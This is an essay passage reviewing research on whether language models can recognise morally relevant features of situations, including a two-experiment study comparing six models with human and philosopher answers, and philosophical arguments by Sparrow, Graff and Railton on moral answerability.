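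### Picking out what matters

A model can give excellent reasons about the features it has noticed and still miss the one that matters. Graff treats noticing as central to moral sensitivity, which he describes as a practical skill of recognising which features of a situation are morally relevant and how. Snoswell and colleagues found only one paper among the 69 in which a model had to do this itself, by extracting the moral details from a raw stream of information. In nearly all the others, the researchers had already trimmed each case to its important facts, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model.

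In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without this help. They gave six language models twelve short cases from published research. Each model had to list the morally relevant features, weight them with numbers adding up to 100, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and say what other information would be useful. Members of the public did the same. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs, without knowing which came from a model.

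For a second experiment, the researchers wrote twelve new cases based on unpublished stories. They removed morally loaded language and left the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. They added answers from professional philosophers, and 586 people judged the results.

The researchers gave each system a score β, with the human answers at 0. The chance that a judge prefers a system's answer to the human one is then

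1 / (1 + e^(−β))

For identifying the relevant features, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.14 on the published cases and −0.35 on the new ones. Converted into percentages, the results were:

| System | Preferred to the human answer, published cases | Preferred to the human answer, new cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
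| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Philosophers | not tested | no clear difference |

Four models beat the human answers on the published cases, but none did on the new ones. Once the models had chosen their features, their reasons and conclusions were about as good as people's. Gemini 1.5 Flash was better than people at identifying what further information it would need, which is relevant to the reply that a model can request information missing from its input.

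The comparison favours the human answers, because Kilov and colleagues collected several for each case and picked the best, but used each model's first answer. A typical person might well have done worse than the models. This can't explain the reversal, since the researchers picked the human answers in the same way both times. But the second experiment also had different cases, different human answers, and judges who lived mostly in Britain instead of North America, and any of these might explain it. The philosophers' answers did no better than the public's. Either philosophers are no better at this, or the judges couldn't recognise better answers, in which case we also learn less about the models.

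All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and neither paper includes results for their successors. Newer models may do much better, but we can't infer that from what they have achieved in other fields. The newest of the six, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did worst on the new cases, and MINT Lab describes another test, MoReBench, in which models' scores in science and mathematics did not predict how well they reasoned about morality.

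Even on the new cases, the models had some help, because they were instructed to look for morally relevant features. A care robot would have to notice unprompted, while counting pills, that the patient's silence when his daughter telephones might matter. For this reason, Snoswell and colleagues want researchers to test models on long, unedited records rather than on excerpts of the few minutes in which something morally important happens.

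### Reading about a practice and taking part in it

A historian who has read thousands of letters about duelling may know better than most eighteenth-century gentlemen what counted as an insult, which apologies were acceptable, and who could refuse a challenge without disgrace. But nobody can challenge the historian to a duel, and he loses no honour if he misjudges a case. Likewise, however much a language model has learned from records of human moral life, it may still not be a participant whom others can hold to account.

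In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) argues that the difference is fundamental. He imagines a man named Adam whose father is in a coma. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps soundly. Sparrow finds this shallow, though he sees nothing wrong with using an app to work out a mortgage. Anyone could do the mortgage calculation, but the decision about his father is Adam's own, and any regret will be his, not the app's. Sparrow also thinks that moral advice has more force when it comes from someone who has faced a similar choice.

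Sparrow is right that Adam can't hand over his responsibility. But the app's advice could still be correct, and Adam might have thought hard about it instead of just obeying. Sparrow's argument concerns who has the standing to decide or advise. Graff sets that question aside and asks only whether a system that isn't a full moral agent could reliably do the right thing.

Being answerable does affect reliability, though. Graff quotes Cavell's observation that whether an excuse for breaking a promise is acceptable depends partly on how you offer it, and on whether you tried to call the promise off first. People who get this wrong hear complaints from those they let down, and mostly learn to do better. The same complaints and apologies extend a practice to new situations. When drones appeared, neighbours had to argue about where it was rude to fly them. A model has no neighbours to complain to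 it, so it has only its bias to go on until it can learn the outcome from what people write afterwards.

It isn't obvious that any of this requires a human body. Railton points out that companies, universities and governments have no feelings, yet they make commitments and take on obligations, and we have partly learned how to hold them to these. But a company can lose money, contracts and its reputation, and the people who run it usually care about those losses. It is much less clear what a language model could lose. For now, the people who built a model or chose to use it have to answer for its bad advice.

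Organisations made up entirely of people can also fail to answer. Graff describes how, between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, when most of them had made honest administrative mistakes. Several members of parliament and journalists concluded that this happened partly because officials relied on checklists and algorithms and had too little freedom to judge individual cases. A language model might have recognised honest mistakes better than a checklist, but the parents would still have needed an official with the authority to listen to them and withdraw the demand for repayment.
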